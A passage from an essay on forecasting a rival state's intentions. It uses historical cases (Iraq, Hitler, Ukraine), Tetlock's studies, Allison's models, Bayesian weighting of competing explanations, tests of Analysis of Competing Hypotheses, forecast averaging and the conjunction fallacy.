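Before the invasion of March 2003, US intelligence judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. In this story, a dictator was hiding an arsenal from the United States and UN inspectors, so a thorough search would find it. Iraq's evasions seemed to confirm the story, because a government with nothing to hide would presumably cooperate.

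The Iraq Survey Group searched the country for weapons after the invasion. *Regime Strategic Intent*, a chapter of its 2004 Duelfer report, concludes that Iraq's WMD capability was essentially destroyed in 1991 and that Saddam Hussein's main goal from then until 2003 was to end UN sanctions. He intended to rebuild some weapons afterwards, mainly because of Iran, which senior Iraqi officials regarded as their principal enemy in the region. He believed that chemical weapons had saved Iraq in its war with Iran in the 1980s. If inspectors proved that he had none left, Iran would know it too. He therefore tried to satisfy the UN enough for it to lift the sanctions while leaving Iran in doubt, and never resolved the contradiction. A ruler bluffing Iran was about as likely to be evasive with inspectors as one hiding weapons, so Saddam's evasiveness was weak evidence that he had them.

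This explanation relies heavily on interviews with prisoners who feared prosecution. According to former officials, Saddam never openly discussed bluffing, and one former minister thought his ego kept him from admitting the weapons were gone. The Iranian motive is therefore well supported but not proven. The hostile reading was badly wrong about Iraq's stockpiles, but it was right about Saddam's ambitions, since he did want weapons again once sanctions ended.

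Saddam misread his rival as well. By late 2002 he had persuaded himself that the United States would not invade, because it already had the military presence it wanted in the region. He expected any attack to resemble the four-day bombing campaign of December 1998.

### When the hostile reading was right

In April 1933, less than three months after Hitler took office, the British ambassador in Berlin, Sir Horace Rumbold, sent London a dispatch about *Mein Kampf*. He warned that Hitler would talk of peace while Germany rearmed. Rumbold saw Hitler as an expansionist ruler with a programme of conquest, and predicted that concessions would not satisfy him.

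Many people in London preferred another explanation, that Germany wanted to undo the Treaty of Versailles and unite German speakers. The remilitarisation of the Rhineland in 1936 and the annexations of Austria and the Sudetenland in 1938 fitted both accounts. The occupation of Prague in March 1939 fitted only the hostile one, because the Czechs were not Germans. The gentler account left out Hitler's ideology, which he had published.

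People who understood what Hitler wanted could still misjudge how he would pursue it. British planners expected massive bombing of London in the first days of a war, but Germany had built its air force largely to support its armies. The heavy raids began only in September 1940, after the fall of France gave Germany bases nearby. Few of the people who understood Hitler's aims foresaw his pact with Stalin in August 1939.

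From late 2021, US and British officials warned that Vladimir Putin was preparing a large invasion of Ukraine, and on 18 February 2022 President Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade. Russia invaded six days later. French intelligence had doubted that it would. General Thierry Burkhard, France's chief of defence staff, explained afterwards that his services had thought conquering Ukraine would do Russia too much harm and that Moscow had other options. They were right about the harm, but wrongly assumed that Putin expected it too.

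Many who predicted the invasion also expected Kyiv to fall within days. Russia had planned a short operation, expecting the government to collapse, but by early April its troops had withdrawn from around the capital. This time the forecasts left out the Ukrainians, whose army and volunteers resisted far better than most forecasters had assumed. Forecasters had also counted Russian units without asking how well they were supplied or whether the soldiers knew they were going to war.

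Whether Russia would invade and whether Kyiv would fall within a month of an invasion are separate questions, so they need separate scores. Suppose one forecaster gives 90% to both, and another gives 20% to an invasion and 30% to Kyiv falling if it comes. The first has Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.01 and 0.81, an average of 0.41. The second has 0.64 and 0.09, an average of about 0.37. The first forecaster does slightly worse overall, despite being the one everybody remembers as right. A government deciding whether to prepare would still much rather have had the first forecaster's answer on the invasion.

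### Why a list of failures misleads

The four cases became famous because they were failures. The same mind-sets also contribute to successes, so we can't tell from these cases how often a single frame fails.

Suppose analysts rely on a single story in 80 out of 100 rivalries and weigh several explanations in the other 20, and one forecast in ten fails badly in each group. A historian who studies all ten failures will find that eight relied on a single story, although relying on one made failure no more likely. Even if the analysts who weighed several explanations had failed three times as often, they would account for only six failures, against eight for the rest. We can therefore infer very little about how often single-story forecasts fail from the share of failures that involved one.

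The records have a similar bias. According to Bird and Bird's collection, the CIA programme that released some 200 documents on the missile gap selects historically significant subjects. That rarely includes years in which analysts correctly predicted that little would happen. Disasters also lead to commissions of inquiry with the power to question witnesses, while false alarms usually lead only to complaints about the expense.

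Successful warnings are especially hard to count, because a warning looks like a false alarm if the government mobilises in response and the rival then calls off its attack. Hindsight also makes it easy to find a rigid "conception" in the files of analysts who failed and sound judgment in the files of those who succeeded. The cases of Hitler and Putin show that hostile readings are not always exaggerated, but we can't calculate a failure rate from six chosen cases.

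### Tetlock's experts

A better approach is to collect the forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did this for about two decades from the mid-1980s and published the results as *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. He recruited 284 people whose work involved commenting or giving advice on political and economic trends. They made roughly 28,000 forecasts, inside and outside their own fields. Typically, they gave probabilities for three outcomes, such as a country's defence spending staying about the same, rising or falling. Most forecasts covered periods of one to five years.

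The experts were overconfident. Events they called impossible or nearly so happened about 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of the events they called certain did not happen. Specialists struggled to outperform experts from other fields. They also struggled to beat a simple extrapolation of past rates when forecasting leadership changes, government policy and economic indicators.

Tetlock gave his experts a questionnaire about how they thought and sorted them into "hedgehogs" and "foxes", labels from an essay by Isaiah Berlin in which the hedgehog knows one big thing and the fox knows many. Hedgehogs liked to explain events with one general theory and were impatient with exceptions. Foxes combined several partial explanations and doubted that politics could be reduced to one. Foxes were better calibrated and better at separating events that happened from those that did not, though even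 they could not match the best statistical models. Hedgehogs gave more extreme probabilities and did particularly badly on longer-range questions in their own specialities, where they knew enough to build a persuasive case for almost any conclusion.

This is the most direct evidence that people who organise the world around one idea forecast less well, but it is a correlation between a general style of thinking and accuracy. Tetlock did not give some experts one story about a rival and others several, so the study can't show that a hedgehog would improve by considering more explanations. It also didn't measure how experts framed any particular rivalry, and someone who is a fox by temperament may still have only one story about Iran.

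The economist Bryan Caplan argued that Tetlock had chosen mostly hard questions, on which specialists disagree, and left out easy ones on which they would have comfortably beaten the public. Defenders of the hedgehogs said that some had deliberately exaggerated dangers because a missed war is worse than a false alarm. Others said that some predictions had nearly come true. Tetlock rescored the forecasts to allow for several such defences, and the gap between hedgehogs and foxes narrowed but did not close.

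Popular accounts have also exaggerated the result. The Long Now Foundation, which hosted a talk by Tetlock, summarised it as showing that pundits predict no better than a "dart-throwing chimp". Tetlock has since rejected that reading, because his experts did better than chance.

### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

A small part of the project asked for much longer forecasts, which could not all be scored until 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered similar questions, and 40 more about border changes and secessions. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly, which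 gave the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

They compared the Brier scores of specialists and other forecasters with those of two simple rules. One rule always predicts no change, and the other always predicts the rate at which changes occurred, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Question and period | Specialists | Other forecasters | Actual rate | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
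| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Specialists were clearly better than the others at forecasting nuclear weapons, but no better on borders. When specialists put the chance of a new nuclear power above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. The researchers had instead expected the nuclear specialists to exaggerate the danger, since their careers depended on it. On borders, both groups underestimated how much would change.

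These results rest on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, and by the study's counting rules Pakistan's 1998 tests supply five of the ten positive outcomes across all the periods, so anyone who happened to be right about Pakistan gained a large advantage. Tetlock and colleagues list as limitations the small samples, a crude measure of expertise, a scale with no values between 0 and 10%, and a pace of about one country a minute. They also had no room for the questionnaire on thinking styles, so the follow-up does not test whether foxes keep their advantage over 25 years.

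It does contain one result about frames. In 1997 the researchers asked forecasters whether nuclear deterrence was fragile or robust. Those who thought it fragile gave much higher probabilities of nuclear war, and the correlation rose from 0.55 for a ten-year period to 0.77 for a hundred years. The same belief had no correlation with their forecasts about which countries would get the bomb. One possible reason is that forecasters could judge which countries would get the bomb from reactors and weapons programmes, but had no nuclear war since 1945 to learn from, so they relied on their general view of the world to forecast war.

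People who thought deterrence was robust also scored better because no nuclear war occurred, so their record depends on a single outcome. Nuclear specialists gave war lower probabilities than the other forecasters did, and their average Brier score was 0.01, against 0.06 for the others (lower is better). Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73. Good forecasts of many small events do not show that someone is right about a rare disaster.

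The study is also useful to anyone forecasting a long rivalry because of how it treats time. People who label a state "aggressive" tend to assume that it will stay so, and may then give almost the same probability for 5 years as for 25. If the risk in each period is f and the periods are independent, the chance of at least one event in T periods is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

A 20% risk every five years becomes 36% over ten years and 67% over 25. The forecasters raised their estimates over time, but those who began at 10% or more generally raised them too little.

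### Building a reference class before citing an analogy

An analyst who expects Sudland to attack may cite Hitler, and a colleague who doubts it may cite the missile gap. Both have chosen a case because of how it ended. Before drawing any analogy, an analyst should assemble a reference class, which is a set of past cases that share features observable before the outcome, regardless of how they turned out.

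Suppose Sudland has massed troops on Norland's border while denying that it will invade. The first analogy that comes to mind is Ukraine in February 2022. The Soviet Union and its allies also attacked after massing forces around Czechoslovakia in 1968, as did Egypt in October 1973 and Iraq near Kuwait in 1990. But Egypt massed forces in the spring of 1973 without attacking, as did the Soviet Union around Poland in 1980, India and Pakistan in their stand-off of 2001–02, and Russia near Ukraine in the spring of 2021. The four attacks in these eight cases don't give a base rate, because these are just the cases people remember, but they do show that the Ukraine analogy alone is weak evidence that Sudland will invade.

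To get a usable rate, the analyst should first write the rule for including cases, for example "at least 50,000 troops within 100 kilometres of a disputed border, outside a scheduled exercise". The cases should then come from a source that includes them regardless of outcome, such as a dataset of military disputes or a complete run of annual estimates. Including scheduled exercises would add many cases that ended quietly and lower the rate sharply, so it is worth reporting the rate with and without them.

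Next, the analyst collects forecasts made at the time and records, for each case, the forecast, the outcome and whether the forecasters relied on one explanation or several. Somebody who does not know the outcome should make that last judgment, though such a person is hard to find for famous cases. Old forecasts are often too vague to score, as Open Philanthropy found when it looked at long-range predictions. The analyst should count the vague ones separately, because dropping them may remove one kind of forecaster more than another.

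Suppose the dispute is over the size of Sudland's future fleet, and the analyst finds 30 old estimates of how many new weapons a secretive rival would deploy. Fourteen were too high, nine were roughly right and seven were too low. The analyst therefore starts with a 14/30 chance, or about 47%, that a new estimate is too high. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be between 30% and 65%. An analyst who had collected only the errors would have started at 14/21, or 67%.

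Often the quickest check is to look at the forecasts made just before and after the famous one. Anyone who cites the missile gap as proof that governments exaggerate a rival's progress, in AI or anything else, should also mention the same agencies' later forecasts of the same missiles. The 1960 forecast was far too high, the September 1961 one was about right, and the 1963 one was too low.

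## Setting rival explanations side by side and combining their forecasts

Norland's analysts can use a reference class to estimate how often armies that gathered on a border went on to attack. To improve on a forecast based on that rate, they need to know why Sudland's army is there, and their first answer may be wrong. They can guard against this by writing down several explanations, working out what each predicts, and giving each a weight that changes with the evidence. Their forecast is then the weighted average of those predictions, so it doesn't rest on one explanation alone.

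### Finding explanations of different kinds

Analysts who look for alternative explanations often produce variations on one idea. "Sudland wants the border province" and "Sudland wants the mines in the border province" both assume that a united government ordered the build-up to get something. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1968) argued that most people who write about foreign policy make this assumption without noticing it. He described two other ways of explaining what governments do, and applied all three to the US blockade of Cuba in October 1962, which followed the discovery of Soviet nuclear missiles on the island.

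In the rational policy model, the analyst treats a nation like a single chess player and looks for a goal that would make its move sensible. Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, specialists on the Soviet Union at the research organisation RAND, explained the Soviet missiles in Cuba this way. They rejected the idea that Moscow was merely probing American intentions, because it was installing not just medium-range missiles but also intermediate-range ones, which were more expensive and easier to see.

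The organisational process model treats a government as several large organisations that follow their own routines, rather than as one rational actor. On this model, the best prediction of what an organisation will do tomorrow is what it is doing today. Before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the American fleet commander had received a war warning and a report that the local Japanese consul was burning papers. Anyone who knew this and assumed a rational government would have expected the fleet to be at sea. Instead, the Navy did on 7 December what it had done on the 6th. In 1962, routines also determined when the Americans found the Soviet missiles in Cuba, since no U-2 spy plane flew over the west of the island between 5 September and 14 October.

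In the bureaucratic politics model, decisions result from bargaining among officials with different jobs and worries. President Kennedy at first wanted an air strike limited to the missiles in Cuba. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued for a blockade, and Kennedy's brother Robert and his aide Theodore Sorensen joined him. The Air Force then reported that it could not be confident that such a limited strike would work, and Kennedy chose the blockade. A week later, civilian experts found that the limited strike had been feasible. On this account, an analyst could not have predicted the choice without knowing about the officials involved, even with a full understanding of American interests.

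Allison conceded that outsiders rarely have the inside information that the organisational and bargaining models require. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a review of the 1999 edition of the book that grew out of this work, Bernstein thought the book failed to explain the crisis and left some of the original conceptual problems unresolved. A forecaster can still use the models to think of possible explanations, such as that Sudland's army may be repeating last year's exercise or that two ministers may be competing to look tough. An analyst who thinks only of Sudland's goals would give both a probability of zero.

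Even if Sudland does act as one player, its purpose is uncertain. International relations scholars distinguish states that seek gain from states that seek security. A gain-seeking Sudland would want the border province even if nobody threatened it. A security-seeking Sudland would accept the present border but fear that Norland would not. Either might send the same brigades to the same valleys, because most forces that can defend a border can also cross it. Each side's precautions may then alarm the other, a problem known as the security dilemma.

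### Working out where the predictions differ

Explanations help a forecaster only if they lead to different expectations. For an invented build-up on Norland's border, the analysts might write:

| Explanation of the build-up | Likely if it is correct | Surprising if it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sudland wants territory | Fuel, ammunition and field hospitals move forward | Sudland accepts inspectors and an equal withdrawal |
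| Sudland fears an attack | Troops dig in, and arrive soon after Norland's own deployments | More troops arrive after Norland pulls back |
| The army is following a routine | The same units come in the same month as last year and leave on schedule | Units that have never trained there arrive |
| The president wants to look strong before an election | Television crews visit, and the troops leave after the vote | The government keeps the build-up secret |

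The explanations also differ over how Sudland would react to Norland. Extra Norland brigades would tend to deter a Sudland that wants territory and frighten a Sudland that fears attack. Whether Sudland adds troops in the month after Norland does is therefore more informative than another month of watching the same camps. (It is also a dangerous experiment to run on purpose, so analysts should look first for past occasions when Norland reinforced the border.)

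Allison used his models to predict when North Vietnam would surrender to the United States. If a nation is a single calculating player, it gives up when the costs of fighting exceed the benefits, so bombing makes surrender more likely. If it is a set of organisations, its leaders learn about the costs late, because armies misjudge their own performance, and its first peace overtures may clash with what its troops are doing. If it is a group of bargaining officials, it surrenders when opponents of the war gain power, and bombing might help or hinder those opponents. In the five past surrenders he had examined, no nation gave up at the moment the costs began to outweigh the benefits.

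These predictions about the effect of bombing differ in useful ways. But North Vietnam never surrendered. American troops left in 1973, and the North conquered the South two years later. Each prediction answered a question that assumed the North would lose. After listing their explanations, analysts should therefore also ask which outcomes all of them rule out.

### Weighting three explanations

Suppose Norland's analysts reduce their list to three explanations, each defined as the main reason for the build-up: aggression, defence and domestic politics. All the numbers here are invented. The analysts start with weights of 70%, 20% and 10%. They put the chance that Sudland attacks within six months at 30% if the reason is aggression, 5% if it is defence and 2% if it is domestic politics. The first figure is well below 100% because governments that want territory often wait, and the others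 are above zero because a frightened or boastful government can blunder into war. The combined forecast is

0.70 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.222, or about 22%.

A month later, satellite photographs show no new fuel depots or field hospitals near the border. The analysts think the probability of this is 0.2 under aggression and 0.6 under each of the other two explanations. To revise the weights, they multiply each explanation's weight by the probability of this evidence under that explanation, then divide each product by the sum of all three. This is Bayes's rule applied to three explanations instead of two.

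| Explanation | Starting weight | Probability of no depots | Product | New weight | Chance of attack | Share of new forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 70% | 0.2 | 0.14 | 44% | 30% | 13.1 points |
| Defence | 20% | 0.6 | 0.12 | 37% | 5% | 1.9 points |
| Domestic politics | 10% | 0.6 | 0.06 | 19% | 2% | 0.4 points |
| Total | 100% | | 0.32 | 100% | | 15.4 points |

The forecast falls from about 22% to about 15%, although aggression is still the most likely explanation. An analyst who forecast from the most likely explanation alone would have said 30% both before and after seeing the photographs.

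The photographs do not help to distinguish defence from domestic politics, so the ratio between them stays at two to one. Their split hardly affects this forecast, which would be 16% if defence had the whole of the remaining 56% and 14% if domestic politics had it. Analysts with limited satellite time should therefore look for evidence that distinguishes aggression from the other explanations. The split between defence and domestic politics would matter much more if the question were whether the troops will go home after Sudland's election.

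The analysts can also check their figures against the opposite result. If the photographs had shown depots, the probabilities would have been 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, and the forecast would have risen to about 25%. Before looking, the analysts had a 68% chance of seeing depots and a 32% chance of seeing none. Weighted by those chances, the two possible forecasts average 22%. Anyone who was sure that the photographs would lower the forecast should have lowered it before looking.

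This calculation treats the missing depots only as a clue to Sudland's motive. But an army without fuel can't attack soon, whatever its government wants. If the lack of depots also halves the chance of attack under the aggression explanation, to 15%, the forecast drops to about 9%. Analysts have to check whether each new piece of evidence changes the attack probabilities as well as the weights.

A rival may also have several motives at once. Allison thought the best account of the blockade would draw heavily on all three of his models. If Sudland's president wants both the province and re-election, the analysts could add that combination as a fourth explanation with its own chance of attack. Otherwise they would have to divide its probability between two explanations, neither of which really describes it.

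The starting weights also need justification, which base rates can partly provide. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) notes that US intelligence assessments of Iraq before the 2003 invasion never mentioned how common weapons of mass destruction were. By their count, about 13% of all countries had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and about 17% of those in the Middle East. Iraq's starting figure should have been higher, because it had used chemical weapons in the 1980s. But writing down a starting figure would have shown how strong the evidence needed to be. Moving from 17% to 95%, for example, requires evidence roughly 90 times as probable if the weapons exist as if they do not.

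### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence analysts are more likely to have learned a method that uses no probabilities. Heuer set out Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, or ACH, in the same book in which he described mind-sets. It has eight steps:

1. List all the reasonable hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently.
2. List the important evidence and arguments, including things one would expect to see but has not seen.
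3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and mark how consistent it is with each hypothesis.
4. Remove evidence that does not help to distinguish the hypotheses, and reconsider the list of hypotheses.
5. Draw a tentative conclusion by trying to disprove each hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it is the likeliest.
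6. Check whether the conclusion depends on a few items that may be mistaken or deceptive.
7. Report the likelihood of every hypothesis, including those that seem less likely.
8. Name future events that would suggest the conclusion is wrong.

Much of this agrees with the border calculation. Working across a row makes the analyst ask how well the same photograph fits each explanation, and the analyst loses nothing by deleting an item that fits them all equally.

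The fifth step is harder to justify. In a common version, analysts rate each item of evidence from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent) and add up only the negative ratings. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example with five items. Hypothesis A has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and hypothesis B has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. B ranks higher because its negative ratings total −1 and A's total −2. But if the ratings from −2 to 2 stand for probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the items are independent, the probability of all the evidence together is 0.066 under A and 0.026 under B, so the evidence favours A by about 2.5 to 1.

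The matrix also has no place for starting weights. The missing depots on Norland's border count only against aggression, so ACH would rank aggression last, even though it still came first when the starting weights were included. Leaving out the weights would help an analyst whose 70% was mere prejudice, which is probably part of the method's appeal.

Governments widely adopted techniques of this kind after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons, and a 2004 US law made structured techniques compulsory in intelligence work. An official US manual calls ACH "highly effective" for handling large amounts of data but cites no evidence for this, as Mandel and colleagues noted.

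### How the method performed in experiments

Cheikes, Brown and colleagues ran one of the first controlled tests of ACH, reported in 2004 in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* and again in 2008 with Paul Lehner as lead author. They recruited 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, and randomly assigned 12 to use ACH. All 24 participants considered three possible causes of a 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. They read 60 items of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the causes after each round.

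The participants mistook evidence against a hypothesis for evidence in its favour, or the reverse, in only 14 of a possible 984 ratings. The bias was in how strongly they rated the evidence. The more they believed a hypothesis after one round, the more favourable to it they tended to rate the next round's evidence. The correlation was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among people with no experience of analysis, it was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without. Among former analysts, ACH made no significant difference. The evidence that ACH reduces this bias therefore comes from 12 people, only five of whom were in the comparison group. The experiment could not test whether ACH leads to more correct answers, because nobody has conclusively established why the gun turret exploded.

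Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on a problem with a correct answer. They randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job, to learn and use ACH or to work in their own way. The analysts had to judge which of four fictitious tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) and how common twelve traits, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. If the traits are independent within each tribe, the correct probabilities are 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

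On average, the analysts' probabilities were 26 percentage points away from the correct ones with ACH and 21 points away without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Purely random answers would have been 33 points away. The captive could belong to only one tribe, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but on average they added up to 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other. The ACH group was much better at recognising which traits were informative, but its probabilities were no more accurate. The correlation between its ratings of the traits and an objective measure was 0.68, against 0.17 in the other group.

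The written notes of the same 50 people suggest why. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined those notes, so its findings are not a second independent test.

| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct tribe as likeliest | 36% | 33% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
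| Took account of how informative the evidence was | 80% | 32% |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 64% | 100% (of 16 who could be checked) |

On the twelve traits alone, the smallest tribe would be the most likely, at about 36%, but its small share of the population lowers that to 8%. This makes the task a severe test of a method that leaves out base rates, but forecasts about rivals depend on base rates too. Only five of the 25 ACH users followed the rule of counting negative ratings alone, while 19 added up evidence on both sides. The experiment therefore shows more about what happens when an organisation teaches ACH than about what would happen if people followed it exactly.

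Another experiment tested the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office taught to Britain's intelligence agencies, using a scenario adapted from the intelligence on Iraq's weapons. ACH had no significant effect on confirmation bias or on how much the order of the evidence influenced people's judgments. However, the experiment had only about a 45% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it could easily have missed one. How credible people found a piece of information depended most on whether they suspected deception.

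These tests involved few people, and none gives good evidence that ACH makes experienced analysts more accurate. Dhami and colleagues doubted that ACH would do better on messy real problems when it failed on a tidy one. But the tribe task supplied every hypothesis in advance, and 48 of the 50 analysts listed all four. It therefore could not show whether ACH helps people think of an explanation they would otherwise have missed, which matters when one story dominates. A sensible compromise is to keep the first, third and eighth steps, which take little effort, and replace the scoring in the fifth with explicit weights and likelihoods.

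### Training, teams and averaging

Some other remedies have better evidence because researchers tested them on forecasts of real events. Chang and colleagues analysed the four annual tournaments in which the Good Judgment Project competed, each with 100 to 150 questions that US intelligence agencies considered relevant to national security. They randomly assigned some volunteers to a course in probabilistic reasoning that lasted less than an hour. It taught them, among other things, to base forecasts on comparable past cases. In every tournament, the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 11% better (lower) than the control group's.

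This gain is modest and would lower a score of 0.20 to between 0.178 and 0.188, but the course required little and the gain recurred every year. Practice also helped, largely independently of the training. The researchers could not tell which parts of the course worked, and the volunteers chose which questions to answer. No one compared the course directly with ACH on the same problems, so the evidence shows only that the course improved accuracy where researchers tested it and that ACH has not yet done so.

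In the first two years of the tournaments, the researchers also randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams, and the teams did better. In scores that Friedman and colleagues compiled from the same project, trained groups did 28% better than untrained individuals, which gives a rough idea of the combined effect of training and teamwork. Training alone would explain less than half of that difference, so teamwork probably contributed a good deal.

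Averaging forecasts is even easier, because the forecasters don't have to meet. Mandel and colleagues averaged analysts' forecasts on the tribe problem after correcting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% would become 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. The table compares the results with two answers that require no analysis and can be calculated from the published details of the task.

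| Source of the four probabilities | Average error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 33 |
| Individual analysts, as given | 23 |
| Individual analysts, corrected to add up to 100% | 15 |
| 25% for every tribe | 13 |
| The tribes' shares of the population | 10 |
| Average of all 50 corrected analysts | 9 |

The correction and the averaging together removed 61% of the original error. Most of the benefit of averaging came from combining the answers of just two or three analysts. Giving more weight to analysts whose answers had been more coherent did not help further.

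As the last three rows show, averaging random answers also reduced the error a great deal, because such averages approach 25% for every tribe, which is not far from the truth. The analysts' average was closer still, and it improved the ranking of the tribes, which averaging random answers did not, so the group had some real knowledge. But anyone who copied the population shares from the briefing would have come almost as close as all 50 analysts combined, though they would have named the wrong tribe as most likely.

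Intelligence agencies have seldom considered correcting analysts' judgments after they are made (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018, *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*). However, US intelligence officers have run an internal prediction market, which combines many people's forecasts through trading. Mandel (2019) favours pooling judgments, but he advised scepticism about the claim that this market outperformed traditional analysis, and about whether any advantage came from the wisdom of the crowd.

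### When everyone shares the frame

Averaging reduces error only to the extent that forecasters make different mistakes. Under the Brier score, the average forecast's score exactly equals the forecasters' average score minus the variance of their forecasts.

| Forecasters | Forecasts | Their average | Mean of their Brier scores | Score of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relying on different explanations | 10%, 20%, 60% | 30% | 0.137 | 0.090 |
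| Sharing one explanation | 55%, 60%, 65% | 60% | 0.362 | 0.360 |

Averaging improves the first group's score by 0.047 and the second group's by 0.002. The improvements would be the same if the event did happen. The second group's close agreement could equally mean that the evidence is strong or that all three members have read the same story, and we can't tell which from the numbers alone.

Adding more people does not solve the problem. If N forecasters make errors of similar size and each pair's errors have a correlation of r, averaging them reduces random error only as much as this number of independent forecasters would:

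N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.7, ten forecasters are worth about 1.4 independent ones, and so are a thousand. If the shared story pushes everyone's estimate in the same direction, averaging does not remove that part of the error.

In the missile gap, for example, the three American forecasts from 1960 ranged from 50 to 200 Soviet launchers and averaged 133, when the true figure was four. Despite their wide range, all three rested on the same assumption about mass deployment, so averaging them could only produce a compromise between versions of it.

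Discussion does not reliably expose a shared assumption either. Cheikes and colleagues describe a 1989 experiment in which pairs of US Army analysts received equal amounts of new evidence for the two most likely routes of an enemy attack. Their confidence in the route they had first favoured was generally high and tended to grow. Dhami and colleagues report an experiment in which nine groups of three students used a collaborative form of ACH. All the groups showed confirmation bias, and it was stronger in groups whose members had begun with similar beliefs. Nine groups are too few to settle much, but the result suggests that a team needs members who really disagree at the start.

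Before their forecasts are averaged, forecasters should therefore each be asked privately, before any discussion, for a probability and the weights they give to the explanations behind it. If ten Norland analysts all give 90% or more of the weight to aggression, their forecasts amount to little more than one. Norland can then look for people with a different starting point, such as a specialist in Sudland's budget or a former officer who knows the army's exercise calendar.

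The forecast also depends on how Norland combines the answers. Suppose ten analysts assume aggression and put the chance of attack at 30%, while an eleventh assumes defence and says 5%. The simple average is 28%, so the dissenter has almost no effect. If Norland instead gives aggression the 44% weight it had after the photographs, and the defensive explanation the remaining 56%, the forecast is 16%. The weights have to come from the evidence for each explanation, because weighting each one by the number of analysts who hold it would return the forecast to 28%.

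## Wording forecast questions so that they do not favour one story

Norland's analysts could weigh several explanations carefully and still produce a slanted forecast if the wording of the question favours one explanation. "Will Sudland attack?" covers more possibilities than "Will Sudland attack to gain control of the strait?", so it should get the higher probability. But people often give the higher probability to questions like the second, which include a motive.

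### Adding a cause or a motive

In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman, the psychologists who ran the disease experiment, questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the superpowers would completely suspend relations, both in 1983. The second event can't be more probable than the first, because it is one way the first could happen. Yet the average estimates published in 1983 were 0.14% for a suspension of relations and 0.47% for both an invasion and a suspension.

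Psychologists call it the conjunction error when people judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people asked about both events find it more natural to consider how likely a break in diplomatic relations would be if the Soviet Union invaded Poland, and that this higher probability raises their estimate. Suppose an invasion has a 1% chance and would lead to a break 40% of the time. The chance of both is then 0.4%, so the chance of a break for any reason must be at least 0.4%. Someone who does not think of Poland may still estimate the chance of a break at 0.1%.

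The estimate was more than three times as high when the question mentioned Poland. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. The mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a real danger, in which case their estimate was the better one and the first group's was too low.

The effect was smaller when the added cause was obvious. The average estimated probability of a 30% drop in US oil consumption was 0.22%, and it rose to 0.36% when the question also included a dramatic increase in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people who imagine such a drop already have a price rise in mind.

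Adding a motive can also make an act seem more likely. The researchers gave 171 students a description of a businessman with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation, and asked them to rank what the police might conclude by how likely it was. When one possibility was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. When the possibility was that he had killed an employee to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% did. They found that a motive has this effect when it explains the act well, seems fairly likely in itself and does not come to mind at once.

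The last condition matters when one story dominates. If everyone already believes that Sudland wants the strait, adding that motive to the question may change their forecasts little, but mentioning the shipyard owners could change them much more.

### Support theory

*Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler's paper of 1994, explains why descriptions matter. Its premise is that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, written s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The probability that A rather than B is true is then

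P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

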